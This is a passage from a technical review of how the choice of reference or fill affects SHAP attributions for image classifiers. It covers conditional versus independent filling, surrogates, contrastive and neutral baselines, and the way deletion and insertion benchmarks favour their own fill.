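| x₁ with the seam detector | ¼, ¼ | 3, −2½ |

Independent filling correctly identifies the pixel that each of the first two classifiers uses. In the third row, it gives pixel 2 a large negative score because of the seam detector, which no real image triggers. That score reflects part of the network, but someone who wants to know why the network gave this grey image its score may not care about the detector.

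Frye and colleagues also answer the complaint about ignored pixels, saying that conditional scores reflect the model's dependence on the information a feature carries, whichever input the model gets it from. But if a classifier's probabilities are exactly right, v(S) becomes the true probability of the class given the pixels in S, so every perfect classifier gets the same explanation. That explanation describes the data, not how the network works. The same problem arises with a flawed classifier that recognises huskies only by the snow. If huskies usually appear on snow, the dog's own pixels make snow more likely and so get credit, which could hide the flaw from someone trying to find it.

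On both sides, the design of the experiments partly determines the result. Janzing and colleagues used linear models and compared the scores with weight × (input − average input). Independent filling came closer, but the earlier derivation showed that this formula is what independent filling gives for a linear model. A linear model also behaves predictably on implausible inputs, so the main objection to independent filling hardly applies.

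Frye and colleagues generated 10,000 data points with 20 features each and trained a model to detect outliers. All the features agreed in ordinary points, apart from noise, but the first five disagreed with the rest in the 1% that were outliers. They counted an explanation of an outlier as wrong unless those five features had the highest scores. With independent filling, a quarter of the explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest. The error rate for conditional filling was far lower. Splicing two ordinary points together can create the disagreement that the model was trained to detect, so the failure is real, but this test is close to the worst case for independent filling.

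In another experiment, a network was trained to predict income from census data and then fine-tuned to stop responding to sex. Its predictions stayed the same for 98.5% of people. Independent filling gave sex a score of zero, while conditional filling gave it roughly the same score as before fine-tuning. Zero is correct as a measure of whether the network uses the sex column, but misleading as a measure of whether its predictions still vary with sex through other columns.

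*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes an attack in which Slack and colleagues built models that relied solely on a sensitive feature, such as race, for realistic data but behaved differently on implausible inputs. Independent filling then gave that feature no credit. Someone could in principle hide an image classifier's reliance on a feature in the same way, by training it to behave differently on mixed images.

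*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) concludes that both choices have serious problems, because independent filling requires implausible inputs and conditional filling requires an extra model of how the features are related. Sarpong and Commey therefore ask authors to state which kind of Shapley value they computed.

### Generative infilling

Conditional filling requires estimating what the missing pixels might have been. For handwritten digits, Frye and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder, a generative model that compresses images into a few numbers and reconstructs them. They added a second encoder that worked from partial digits, so the model could produce several plausible completions for each coalition. Averaging the classifier's output over these completions gives an estimate of v(S).

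They also tried skipping the images. They trained a surrogate, a second network that receives a partial digit and directly predicts the classifier's output for the full one. To compare the methods, they measured the mean squared difference between each method's v(S) and the classifier's output for the full digit:

| Method | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Independent filling | 0.0448 |
| Generative infilling | 0.0257 |
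| Surrogate | 0.0121 |

The exact conditional average has the lowest possible error by this measure. The results therefore show how well each method estimates that average, but not whether it is the right thing to estimate.

The surrogate also needed about a tenth as many model evaluations as infilling. But each classifier needs its own surrogate, while one infilling model can be used for every classifier trained on the same data. These digits were small black-and-white images, and filling in half a colour photograph is much harder.

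A plausible fill is also not always the best at removing information. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, split a network's output into effects that each require a certain set of pixels to be present, as in the classic proof of Shapley's theorem. For each fill, they measured how much of these effects survived masking and how much the fill added. Lower is better:

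| Fill | MNIST digits | CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| Mean | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Blur | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Conditional | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Learned | 0.22 | 0.12 |

Conditional filling scored better than the simple fills on the photographs but worse than the mean on digits. Zeros scored worst on digits, which is some evidence against the view that black is a natural reference for them. The learned fill came from Ren and colleagues' own method, which searches for values that reduce such effects, so its low scores are partly by design. They also argue that an image that looks odd to a person need not produce abnormal features in the network. An image that looks normal can also produce abnormal features, so looking at the mixed images is not enough to judge them.

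### Dropping patches

Dropping a transformer's patches requires no fill and no extra training, but it works only for networks that can accept an incomplete set of patches. The base value v(∅) becomes the network's output when it receives no patches, so there is no reference image. The attributions still add up to f(x) − v(∅).

Superpixel borders rarely line up with the patch grid. Jain and colleagues dropped a patch if any part of it was missing, which removes slightly more of the image than intended. This rule would also affect Shapley values. If a patch crosses the border between two superpixels, the network receives it only when both are kept, so the two would share the credit for it equally, even if one covers nearly all of the patch. Using whole patches as the players avoids this, but the regions are then squares that ignore the outlines of objects.

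### Training on masked images

Networks can learn to handle missing patches. When Jain and colleagues retrained their ResNet with half the patches blacked out, its predicted labels became much more stable under masking. But explanations of the retrained network may not apply to the original.

Covert and colleagues instead fine-tuned a copy of the classifier, again called a surrogate. They hid a random number of patches and trained the copy to match the original's probabilities for the full image. Many different images can contain the same visible patches, so the best the copy can do is predict the average:

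$$g(x_S) = E[f(z)\mid z_S = x_S]$$

Here g is the surrogate. The result estimates the conditional average without any generated images. After this training, filling the patches with zeros worked about as well as making the network ignore them, because the network had learned to recognize missing patches.

They then trained another transformer to produce the Shapley values for all 196 patches in one pass. It was as accurate as Kernel SHAP with about 120,000 model evaluations. However, the method first requires two rounds of training for each classifier, so it saves time only if there are many images to explain.

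Because the surrogate estimates a conditional average, it can again give credit to pixels the classifier ignores. Its attributions add up to g(x) − g(∅), where g(x) is the surrogate's output for the full image. If g(x) differs from f(x), the attributions can pass an additivity check for the surrogate and still not add up to the original classifier's output.

A classifier trained with masking from the start needs no surrogate, so it avoids the second problem. It also changes the dispute about ignored pixels, because if such a network learns to rely on pixel 2 whenever pixel 1 is masked, then pixel 2's credit reflects something the network does.

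### Correcting the output

Sridhar and colleagues propose a correction that takes much less computation and adjusts the classifier's logits without changing the classifier itself. If z is the vector of logits for a masked image, the corrected vector is Wz + b, where the weight matrix W and the constants b are trained so that predictions for masked images match those for the complete ones. They report that this often reduced the bias more than retraining or masking the transformer's attention did. Retraining still worked very well on brain scans, reducing the divergence to 0.0007.

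For Shapley values of logits, however, a single correction of this kind can do very little. By the additivity axiom, the corrected attributions for class c are

$$\phi_i^{(c)\,\text{new}} = \sum_k W_{ck}\,\phi_i^{(k)}$$

The constants b cancel because they are the same for every coalition, so correcting a steady tilt towards "healthy" does not change the map. The weights only mix the existing maps of the different classes. Sridhar and colleagues recommend a separate correction for each fraction of missing patches. The weights can then change the scores in other ways, but the constants still add the same amount to every region. When the explained output is a probability, b does matter, because softmax is nonlinear.

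## Matching the reference to the question asked

Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, treat the reference's influence on an explanation as part of the question being asked, rather than as a distortion to be addressed with better fills or corrected logits. They draw on the view in cognitive psychology that people explain a surprising outcome by contrasting it with a normal one. In their example, grading software gives a student's submission a B+. The student probably wants to know what separated it from an A−, so the references should be the submissions that got an A−, not all submissions.

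One can ask why a photograph scores higher for "dog" than a blank image, an average image, or a photograph of a wolf. For the earlier dog photograph, the attributions summed to 10.5 points with a mixed background set but only 1.4 with a set of dog photographs. The dog's head may get a large score in the first map and almost none in the second, since every reference in the second set also shows a dog. The two maps don't contradict each other, because each explains the photograph's score relative to a different background set.

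Merrick and Taly's clearest demonstration uses loan data. Their model gave a rejected applicant a default risk of 0.28, and they explained it against two background sets:

| | All applications | Accepted applications |
|---|---|---|
| Base value | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Recently opened accounts | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Address | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Credit score | 0.00 | 0.02 |
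| Income | 0.00 | 0.02 |

An applicant who saw only the first column would conclude that income and credit score had nothing to do with the rejection. Many of the other applicants were also rejected, so comparing with all of them hides some of the differences between this applicant and those who got loans.

### Reporting the spread across references

Merrick and Taly also use the spread of the single-reference attributions to put an approximate 95% confidence interval around their average:

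$$\bar\phi_i \pm 1.96\,\frac{s_i}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where N is the number of references and sᵢ is the standard deviation of feature i's attribution across them. The interval needs no extra Shapley calculations, but a program has to keep the scores for each reference. For Deep SHAP, it covers the sampling of references and leaves out the error in the backward pass.

In a model of hourly bicycle rentals, 100 random references gave the hour of day an attribution of −10, with an interval from −36 to 15. Using the whole test set as references narrowed the interval to between 0 and 5.1. This small average was still misleading, because the hour had the largest absolute attribution of any feature in over 60% of the comparisons with individual references.

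One remedy is to group the references by the attributions they produce, which can reveal comparisons that the overall average hides. Merrick and Taly did this for a model that gave a well-educated person a low chance of a high income. Education's attribution was −0.01 averaged over all references, but −0.47 in one group containing 2.1% of them. All these examples use tabular data with five features, and a photograph's thousands of pixels would make the groups harder to find and interpret.

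### Questions that nobody states

The contrastive view assumes that someone has chosen a question, but in practice a software default or whichever training images were at hand often determines it. Sarpong and Commey write that users "rarely see" the mathematical choices behind an explanation, though they offer this as an observation, not a user-study result. A heatmap usually shows the explained image and the colours but not the reference, so someone who sees a red patch on a dog's head cannot tell whether the comparison was with a black rectangle or with other dogs.

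Sarpong and Commey count dependence on the reference as a failure only if researchers don't report the reference, or if they present the attributions as the only correct ones when those attributions depend on a setting. Otherwise, they call the dependence "the correct behaviour".

That is a reasonable rule for reporting, but it makes the defence very permissive. Any set of exact Shapley values is a correct answer to some question, even if it is one nobody would ask, such as why a classifier gives a photograph a higher "dog" score than it gives random noise. Naming the reference doesn't make a comparison relevant, though it does let readers reject an irrelevant one.

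A question about output levels is also too vague to determine a reference. In the two-pixel crow example, the black and white references had the same output but led to opposite explanations. The question has to specify the comparison images as well as their score.

### Choosing a subgroup of the training data

In their 2021 paper on Deep SHAP, Chen and colleagues choose references from a subgroup that resembles the case being explained. They trained a network on health-survey data to predict death within 15 years and explained its prediction for a 74-year-old man. Age and sex had large attributions when the references came from the general population. When the references were other older men, sex had no attribution, age had a smaller one, and physical activity had a larger one. The attributions for sex and age shrank because the man matched the new references in sex and nearly matched them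 in age.

Chen and colleagues found subgroups automatically by using k-means to sort people into eight clusters by age and sex. To explain a prediction for one person, they used the members of that person's cluster as the background set. This differs from using cluster centres as a few references for the whole population. Chen and colleagues recommend clustering on meaningful features that people cannot change, so that more of the credit goes to features they can change, such as exercise.

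Chen and colleagues tested the explanations for older men by hiding features in order of attribution and recording how the output changed. References from the cluster did substantially better than references from the general population. However, the test replaced hidden features with the average values for older men, so it measured only how well the explanations worked for comparisons with older men. They intended this, since they wanted to know whether the new references suited the new question.

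They did not try the method on photographs, which have no obvious counterpart to age and sex. One could group photographs by class or setting, for example by comparing a dog on a lawn only with other outdoor scenes. Grass would then probably get less credit. But if the classifier relies on grass to recognise dogs, this choice would also hide that shortcut, so someone looking for shortcuts should include indoor photographs in the reference.

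### Generating an image of a rival class

To explain why a network chose "apple" over "orange", one can subtract the "orange" map from the "apple" map. Shih, Tien and Karnin (2020) argue in *GANMEX* that this is not enough when the reference is an all-zero image. The probability of "orange" is close to zero for a photograph of an apple and probably stays there as the photograph fades to black. The "orange" map is then almost empty, so subtracting it hardly changes the "apple" map. The argument is weaker for logits, because a rival class's logit can change a lot while its probability stays near zero.

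They solve this by comparing the photograph with a similar image of the rival class. An orange of the same size in the same place matches the apple's outline, so the outline gets no credit and the attributions fall on the colour. Giving no credit to pixels that match the reference caused trouble with black references, but it is useful here because the matching pixels are the ones that do not distinguish the two classes.

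Few training sets contain such a matching image, so Shih and colleagues generate one. They use a generative adversarial network, in which a generator produces images while a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. The generator takes the explained image x and the name of a rival class c and produces the reference r. Training minimises

$$\lambda_1\log\bigl(1-D(r)\bigr)-\lambda_2\log p_c(r)+\lambda_3\lVert x-x'\rVert_1+\lambda_4\lVert x-r\rVert_1$$

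D(r) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that r is a real image, so the first term rewards realism. The second term uses p_c(r), the probability the explained classifier gives to the rival class. In the third term, x′ is the image the generator produces when it converts r back to the original class, and it should match x. The last term keeps the reference close to the explained image. The double bars denote the sum of absolute pixel differences, and the λs set the weight of each term.

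For a handwritten 0 with 6 as the rival, the generator kept the C-shaped left side, erased the stroke at the top right and closed the lower loop. The attributions then fell mainly on the changed parts. In a test with coloured digits, the last term was needed to keep the reference the same colour as the original.

To measure the effect, Shih and colleagues used images of objects pasted onto scenes and trained a classifier to treat every pair of object and scene as a separate class. If two classes share a scene, the attributions should fall on the object, and if they share an object, on the scene. The score is the average absolute attribution per pixel in the shared part divided by the average in the part that differs, so lower is better:

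| Reference | Same scene, different object | Same object, different scene |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.711 | 2.440 |
| Nearest training image of the rival class | 0.850 | 1.254 |
| Random training images of the rival class | 0.610 | 1.074 |
| Generated image of the rival class | 0.459 | 1.027 |

The generated references did best in both columns. But when only the scene differed, the shared object still got slightly more attribution per pixel than the scene. The score also depends heavily on the generator, since any generator that left the shared part unchanged would get a perfect 0, whatever the classifier had learned. These figures are for integrated gradients. Shih and colleagues also used the references with Deep SHAP and report that the digit maps ignored strokes common to both classes.

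When the training included the explained classifier, replacing its trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, changed both the generated references and the maps. When a separately trained network predicted the class instead, the same replacement left both almost unchanged. The maps therefore changed with the classifier largely because the references did.

Each explained image gets its own reference and so its own base value, so scores are hard to compare between images. The quality of the references also depends on the number of classes, the number of images per class and the image size. Shih and colleagues leave open how to make the method work with many classes.

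### Learning a fill that removes effects

Ren and colleagues hold that only some fills represent absence correctly. They disagree with the idea that choosing a different reference just means asking a different question. In their view, a correct fill leaves the fewest separate effects in the explanation, where each effect requires a certain set of pixels to be present.

In their example, f = (x₁ − 2)(x₂ − 3), the input (3, 4) gives an output of 1. With (2, 3) as the reference, the output is 0 unless both values come from the input, so the only effect is the one that requires both, and the Shapley values are ½ and ½. With (1, 1) as the reference, the output is 2 when neither value comes from the input, −2 when only the first does, −1 when only the second does and 1 when both do. Reproducing these outputs takes four effects: 2 for the empty coalition, −4 for the first value, −3 for the second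 and 6 for the pair. The Shapley values are then −1 and 0.

Ren and colleagues call the second pair of values incorrect. On Merrick and Taly's view, the values correctly explain why the output is 1 for the input and 2 for (1, 1). The Shapley formula does not determine which view is right. Ren and colleagues appeal to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation, but a user may have good reason to ask about (1, 1).

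Listing every effect is impossible for a photograph, so the method looks for a fill that minimizes the effects of small coalitions, which for images contain at most about a fifth of the parts. It starts from zeros or mean values, restores parts of the image while most are still missing, and measures how much each restored part changes the output or the network's internal features. Gradient descent then adjusts the fill to reduce those changes. Both starting points led to similar fills, apart from a few pixels.

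The earlier comparison of surviving effects, in which the learned fill scored best, used only 20 digits and 20 CIFAR-10 photographs. Ren and colleagues also built a decision tree for digit images and derived true Shapley values from its structure. The learned fill produced accurate values for 96.84% of the inputs they scored, compared with 92.99% for zeros, 92.93% for the mean and 93.37% for SHAP's usual background. But Ren and colleagues defined the true values using their own rule for absence, so the test shows that the method can find the fill that fits this rule, not that the fill suits a particular user's question. They list heavy computation as the method's main shortcoming.

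### Finding a point on the decision boundary

If a bank rejects every applicant whose predicted risk is above 0.5, an applicant may want to know what pushed their prediction past 0.5. *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (Izzo, Lipani and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses a reference whose output equals the decision threshold, and calls this output neutral because it favours neither decision.

Many inputs can have the same neutral output, so the method narrows the choice by treating every feature alike. For a single-layer model, each feature with a positive weight takes its value at the same quantile p of the data, and each feature with a negative weight takes its value at quantile 1 − p. The search starts at p = 0, where the output is lowest, and raises p until the output reaches the threshold.

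Suppose two pixels have intensities spread evenly from 0 to 2, and a classifier labels an image positive if its score, 2x₁ − x₂ − 1.6, is above 0. A reference that uses the p quantile for x₁ and the 1 − p quantile for x₂ is (2p, 2 − 2p), and its score is 6p − 3.6. Setting p = 0.6 gives the reference (1.2, 0.8), which has a score of 0. The image (2, 0) has a score of 2.4, and its attributions are 2(2 − 1.2) = 1.6 and −1(0 − 0.8) = 0.8. Because the base value is 0, each attribution is the amount that pixel contributed to the image's score above the threshold.

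For a network with hidden layers, the method must search separately for a reference for each of many small single-layer models. If the network has hidden layers of 100 and 50 units and one output, the method finds 100 × 50 = 5,000 references for different parts of the network. The computation grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers, which rules out using the method on most image networks.

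Izzo and colleagues tested the method on 100 synthetic data sets with five features each and on credit-card data with 23 features. They replaced features with their reference values and measured the absolute log-odds, which are zero at a probability of 0.5. Only the neutral reference brought this measure steadily down to zero on both kinds of data. The measure had to end at zero with this reference, because replacing every feature with its neutral value produces a neutral output. They also replaced the highest-ranked features with averages and retrained the model. In that test, a background sample gave the best feature ranking on the synthetic data, and the neutral reference gave the best ranking on the credit-card data.

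None of these experiments uses images or more than two classes. Hentschel points out that with ten classes, a neutral output has to satisfy nine conditions at once, which generally can't be done by adjusting a single p. The search can also end at a combination of values that rarely occurs in the data.

### Training images with an average output

Hentschel's working paper of July 2026 replaces the constructed point with real training images. It starts from the question of why the output for an image differs from the average output, and chooses references whose own outputs are close to that average. For a classifier, the procedure is as follows:

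1. Run the network on the training images and average their centred logits. This gives a neutral output with one number per class.
2. Measure the distance of each image's output from the neutral one, allowing for how the classes' logits vary and correlate.
3. Select the 100 images with the smallest distances.
4. If their average output is off to one side, shift the centre of the selection the other way and select the 100 nearest images again. Keep the shift that brings the average closest to neutral.

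The last step is necessary because images can all be fairly near the neutral output but lie mostly on one side of it.

A random background set also has an average output close to neutral if it is large enough, but the outputs of its individual members can be far above or below neutral. Hentschel's two-feature regression example shows that restricting the background to near-neutral points changes the attributions. The model is (x₁ − 1)² + x₂, both features have a mean of 0, and the average output is 2. The input (0, 0) has an output of 1, so its attributions must sum to −1. With the whole population as the background, the attributions are −1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. The near-neutral points have a higher average x₂, about 0.56, so the attributions become about −0.44 and −0.56.

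The base value is 2 in both cases, but over half the credit has moved to x₂, even though the input's x₂ is exactly the population average. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the goal is to compare the input with typical data or with data that produce a typical output.

Hentschel also adapts the method to a choice between two classes, using training images in which those classes tie for the highest logit as references. The attributions then sum to a smaller total than with Shih and colleagues' rival image. Suppose the logit for "8" minus the logit for "3" is 6 for the explained digit and −5 for a generated 3. The attributions for that difference sum to 11 if the generated 3 is the reference, but only to 6 with tied images, for which the difference is 0.

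### The digit experiment

Hentschel tested the method on 1,797 handwritten digits of 8 by 8 pixels. A network with two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units trained on 70% of them and classified 98.15% of the remaining 540 correctly. Kernel SHAP then explained all 540 test images with each of five backgrounds. To measure stability, Hentschel redrew the random and generated sets 1,000 times, keeping the network, the explained images and the sampling of coalitions the same:

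| Background | Distance from the neutral output | Change in attributions on redrawing | Overlap in the top ten pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black image | 2.13 | 0 | 100% |
| Mean image | 0.83 | 0 | 100% |
| 100 random training images | 0.27 | 10% | 92% |
| 100 generated images | 0.28 | 7% | 93% |
| 100 near-neutral training images | 0.16 | 0 | 100% |

The generated images came from a simple statistical model of the pixels, and Hentschel kept the 100 closest to neutral. The changes are relative to the typical size of an attribution. With Kernel SHAP's sparsity penalty off, the attributions summed correctly for every background, so the sum was no help in choosing between the references, even though the black image was 13 times as far from neutral as the proposed set.

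The most useful result for everyday practice is how much the rankings vary between random reference sets. Rankings from two sets of 100 images shared about nine of their top ten pixels, out of 64. Chance would give between one and two, but the tenth pixel in a published ranking may still be there only because of which images were drawn.

The case for the near-neutral set is less clear. Its advantage in distance is partly due to the small size of the random sample it is compared with. The distances are scaled so that the outputs have a spread of about 1 in each of nine independent directions, so the average output of N random images typically lies about √(9/N) from neutral. That is 0.3 for 100 images, close to the 0.27 in the table, and 0.15 for 400. Using all of the roughly 1,260 training images would reduce the distance to zero if the neutral output is their average, and would also eliminate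 the variation between random samples.

Hentschel reports the distance for the average of the chosen set but not for its individual members, although the method is meant to find images that are each close to neutral. A network with 98% accuracy is confident about most digits, so few may have an output near the average. Those that do are likely to be badly written or ambiguous, and using them as the reference would explain why this digit was easier to classify than a confusing one. Hentschel acknowledges that near-neutral images may be scarce and recommends reporting the gap when they are.

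The black image also has zero variation, so zero variation is not a sign of quality. Choosing the references by a fixed rule removes the randomness of the draw, but a different training sample or a retrained network would still lead to a different set. The experiment also did not test whether attributions computed with the near-neutral references identified the pixels that affected the network's output. It used one small fully connected network and 64 pixels, so the 10% and 92% are not estimates for colour photographs, convolutional networks or Deep SHAP.

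### What to report with a map

Sarpong and Commey's July 2026 survey offers a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions, as a proposal rather than an agreed standard. The first three items cover the model and the exact output, the definition of a feature and any processing of the scores for display, and the reference. The next four cover the value function, the sampling of coalitions, the axioms the method satisfies, and the number of samples and random seeds. The last three are a check that the map depends on the trained model, a measure of faithfulness or stability, and the known failures that might apply.

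One of their examples, an integrated-gradients map for a ResNet-50, explains the logit of the predicted class relative to a reference blurred over 30 pixels. It doesn't give the value of that logit for the original or the blurred image, so a reader could repeat the calculation but couldn't tell from the report how large a difference the map divides among the pixels. For SHAP maps, the list should also include the base value and the error in the sum of the attributions as separate items.

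For the dog photograph, a record of the main settings and results could be as short as this:

| Item | Deep SHAP | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Output | logit for "dog", 12.4 | logit for "dog", 12.4 |
| Reference | random training photographs, all classes | random training photographs, all classes |
| References and seed | 100, seed 7 | 100, seed 7 |
| Coalitions and seed | none | 2,000, seed 8 |
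| Segmentation | none, single pixels | SLIC, 50 regions, compactness 20 |
| Base value | 1.9, standard error 0.4 | 1.9, standard error 0.4 |
| Sum of attributions | 10.4993 | 10.5 |
| Sum error | 0.0007 | 0 |

Because Kernel SHAP's sum error is zero by construction, its column should also give the change in the scores under a second coalition seed.

A seed reproduces the background set only for someone who has the same training images in the same order, so publishing a list of the background images is safer. The caption can also state the question: "Why does this photograph score 10.5 points higher for 'dog' than 100 random training photographs do on average?" If the reference is a single image, printing it beside the heatmap takes little space and lets readers see which pixels match it.

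## Testing whether one reference is better than another

Printing the reference beside a map shows readers what the image was compared with, but not whether another reference would better identify the pixels the classifier relies on. Researchers usually try to test this by removing a map's highest-ranked pixels and recording how far the classifier's output falls.

### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced the two most common tests in *RISE* (2018). The deletion test has four steps:

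1. Rank the pixels by attribution, highest first.
2. Replace the first batch of pixels with a fill, run the classifier, and record its output for the class.
3. Replace the next batch and run the classifier again, until the whole image is fill.
4. Plot the output against the share of pixels replaced and measure the area under the curve. A small area means that the output fell early, which counts in the map's favour.

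The insertion test starts from an image made only of fill and restores the pixels in the same order, so a larger area under the curve is better. Both tests depend only on the ranking of the pixels, so doubling every attribution, or breaking local accuracy without changing the order, leaves the score unchanged.

The deletion test is also called pixel flipping. *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025) defines it with "a placeholder value" for the removed pixels, and researchers have chosen very different placeholders. *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025) uses a heavily blurred copy of the image and replaces 1.8% of the pixels at a time. The review *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) uses a simple inpainting algorithm, which fills gaps from their surroundings.

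A partly deleted image is a mixed image of the kind SHAP uses, with the fill as the reference, so the deletion curve plots the value function v(S) as pixels are removed in one order. The curve's first drop is the output lost when only the top-ranked part is missing, which is that part's occlusion score. Sarpong and Commey describe occlusion as a Shapley estimate from one coalition and say it is unbiased if the part is independent of the rest of the image, but it can be biased even then. In the first two-pixel example, removing either pixel lowers the output by 1, twice its Shapley value, however the pixels vary in the data.

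### How a reference wins its own test

Because the test needs a fill, it can favour attributions computed with the same fill. A linear classifier shows this clearly. Let the logit be f(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ + 5x₂ and the image (2, 1), so the output is 9. With a black reference, the attributions are 4 and 5, and pixel 2 ranks first. With a grey reference of intensity 1, they are 2 and 0, and pixel 1 ranks first. Adding up the outputs after each step gives a simple version of the area:

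| Test and fill | Black-reference map (pixel 2 first) | Grey-reference map (pixel 1 first) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, black | 4 + 0 = 4 | 5 + 0 = 5 | black |
| Deletion, grey | 9 + 7 = 16 | 7 + 7 = 14 | grey |
| Insertion, black | 5 + 9 = 14 | 4 + 9 = 13 | black |
| Insertion, grey | 7 + 9 = 16 | 9 + 9 = 18 | grey |

Each reference wins both tests that use it as the fill. The same happens in any linear classifier. If u₁, u₂, …, u_d is the order of removal and φ the attributions for the test's own fill, the deletion score is

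$$\sum_{k=1}^{d} v\bigl(N\setminus\{u_1,\dots,u_k\}\bigr) = d\,f(x) - \sum_{k=1}^{d}(d-k+1)\,\phi_{u_k}$$

The earliest removals have the largest coefficients, so the score is lowest when the pixels with the largest φ are removed first. No other reference can give a lower score than the test's own fill, although one that gives the same ranking can match it.

In a nonlinear classifier, a different ranking can get a better deletion score than exact Shapley values, even with the matching fill. In the earlier example of a cat's face, its body and a red marker, the Shapley values were 3, 3 and 1. Removing the face, then the body, then the marker leaves outputs of 5, 3 and 0, which sum to 8. Removing the face, then the marker, then the body leaves 5, 2 and 0, which sum to 7. The second order has the lower, and therefore better, deletion score but contradicts the Shapley ranking, so a poor score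 doesn't prove that the Shapley values are inaccurate.

A map can also score well because the method that produced it was optimized for the test. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains its attribution method directly on a smooth version of the deletion and insertion scores. High scores then show that the training worked, but they are not independent evidence that the maps are right.

### Eleven fills on ImageNet

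In a paper dated June 2024 that appeared online in December 2025, Picard and colleagues measured how much the fill matters in real networks. They used more than 20,000 explanations across two older designs, a ResNet50V2 and a vision transformer. In the first deletion experiment on the ResNet, they compared over 15 attribution methods on more than 2,000 ImageNet photographs.

The eleven fills fell into four groups:

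- single values: zero, a random colour, and the data set's mean and median colours;
- noise: uniform and normal;
- fills from the image itself: its mean colour, and its own pixels shuffled either across the whole image or locally;
- frequency changes, which scramble either the strength (magnitude) or the position (phase) of the image's wave patterns.

The text lists integrated gradients, occlusion, RISE and several gradient methods among those tested, but no SHAP method. It does cite Lundberg and Lee's paper as an example of a perturbation method. Its results are therefore relevant to SHAP mainly because SHAP shares the problem of choosing a fill.

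For both networks, the deletion ranking of the methods changed substantially with the fill, so someone could favor a particular method by choosing a fill that suited it. The insertion ranking was much more stable for the ResNet and somewhat less so for the transformer.

Insertion can rank the methods in the same order for every fill and still be untrustworthy. Picard and colleagues measured how unusual each partly filled image was by its distance, in the network's internal features, from the nearest training image. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, whereas most of the deletion score came from images close to it. They suggest that because insertion starts from pure fill, it gives the highest score to whichever method most quickly produces an image close to the training data. All the fills share this problem, which may be why the ranking stays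 the same.

They also proved that, for a linear classifier with a fill of zeros, the best deletion ranking orders pixels by weight times intensity, as in the black rows of the table. When uniform noise between 0 and 1 is added to each pixel instead, the best ranking puts the smallest weights first, not the largest as they state. The noise brightens a pixel by ½ on average, so in the two-pixel example, starting with pixel 1, which has the smaller weight, gives outputs of 10 and 12.5. This is a lower total than the 11.5 and 12.5 from starting with pixel 2. Their broader point still holds, because the best ranking under noise depends only on the weights and not on the image.

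Rankings can still depend on how pixels are filled when the deletion score is subtracted from the insertion score, a combination meant to make them agree. Bluecher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, reported consistent rankings across 40 ways of filling pixels. Picard and colleagues tested the combined score on twelve methods with ten fills, and the ranking still changed. They think the earlier study lacked fills that remove a lot of information. The ranking also changes in the linear example. With black fill, the black-reference map has a combined score of 10 and the other map has 8, while with grey fill the scores are 0 and 4.

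On Merrick and Taly's view, these disagreements are not necessarily errors, because each fill tests a different comparison. A black fill tests how well a map explains the image's difference from black, and a grey fill tests how well it explains the difference from grey. A paper that uses only one fill should not present the winner as the best method in general.

### Removing information without making strange images

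Picard and colleagues want a fill to remove the information in a region while keeping the image similar to the network's training images. They measured removal by how much the size of the logits fell as the fill covered more of the image. None of the common fills did both well, and those that removed more information generally produced images less like the training images.

Strange images can distort a deletion curve in either direction. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) added random masking to its comparison and concluded that scattered missing pixels lower the output by more than the loss of information alone would. In the experiment in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, integrated gradients produced by far the fastest early fall but then levelled off. The review links this pattern to adversarial examples, in which small changes to an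 input fool a network. The early fall may therefore have occurred because changing those pixels confused the network, not because they contained its main evidence.

A fill that hides too little causes the opposite problem. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compared eight ways of colouring missing superpixels. Filling each superpixel with its own mean colour changed the predicted probability much less than filling them all with a single colour, especially when the superpixels were small. Small superpixels are nearly uniform, so their mean colours preserve most of the picture. With such a fill, even an accurate map would get a poor deletion score.

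Inpainting with a generative model can hide the difference between maps. In one of Picard and colleagues' examples, one map selected random pixels and another selected a structured area. The generative model restored the same content in both cases, so the two maps got identical deletion scores.

Their own fill is an image made for the network under test. They start with the average strengths of the wave patterns in the training images and adjust only the phases, searching for an image x* whose features just before the last layer are as close to zero as possible:

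$$x^* = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\!\left(r e^{i\varphi^*}\right), \qquad \varphi^* = \arg\min_{\varphi}\,\bigl\lVert h\bigl(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\bigr)\bigr\rVert^2$$

Here r holds the average strengths of the wave patterns, φ holds their phases (not attributions), 𝓕⁻¹ turns the patterns back into an image, and h gives the features before the last layer. If the search succeeds completely, the logits equal the last layer's bias terms. The resulting images looked very different across networks. They balanced removing information and staying near the training data better than the other fills did.

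This doesn't establish that the new fill identifies the best explanation. Zero features give equal logits only if the last layer's constants are equal, and Picard and colleagues acknowledge that the search may not find the best image. The fill is also only one reference, and in the linear example any fill would favour the attributions computed against it, however carefully it was chosen.

### The digit test of 2017

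Lundberg and Lee ran a short deletion test when they masked up to 20% of the pixels in 20 digit images to turn an 8 into a 3. They say that the masking matches the earlier DeepLIFT experiment, but the main text of their paper gives neither the value of a masked pixel nor Kernel SHAP's reference. If masked pixels were set to black, masking could turn an 8 into a 3 by removing strokes on the left, but it could not add the strokes needed to turn a 3 into an 8.

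Masking with black would favour a black reference. With a black reference, only ink can get credit, but with a background set of digits, empty areas can too. Masking an empty area with black changes nothing, so if a map correctly credited that area, part of its 20% would be wasted. The experiment compared methods rather than references, so it cannot show that black was a better choice than a background set.

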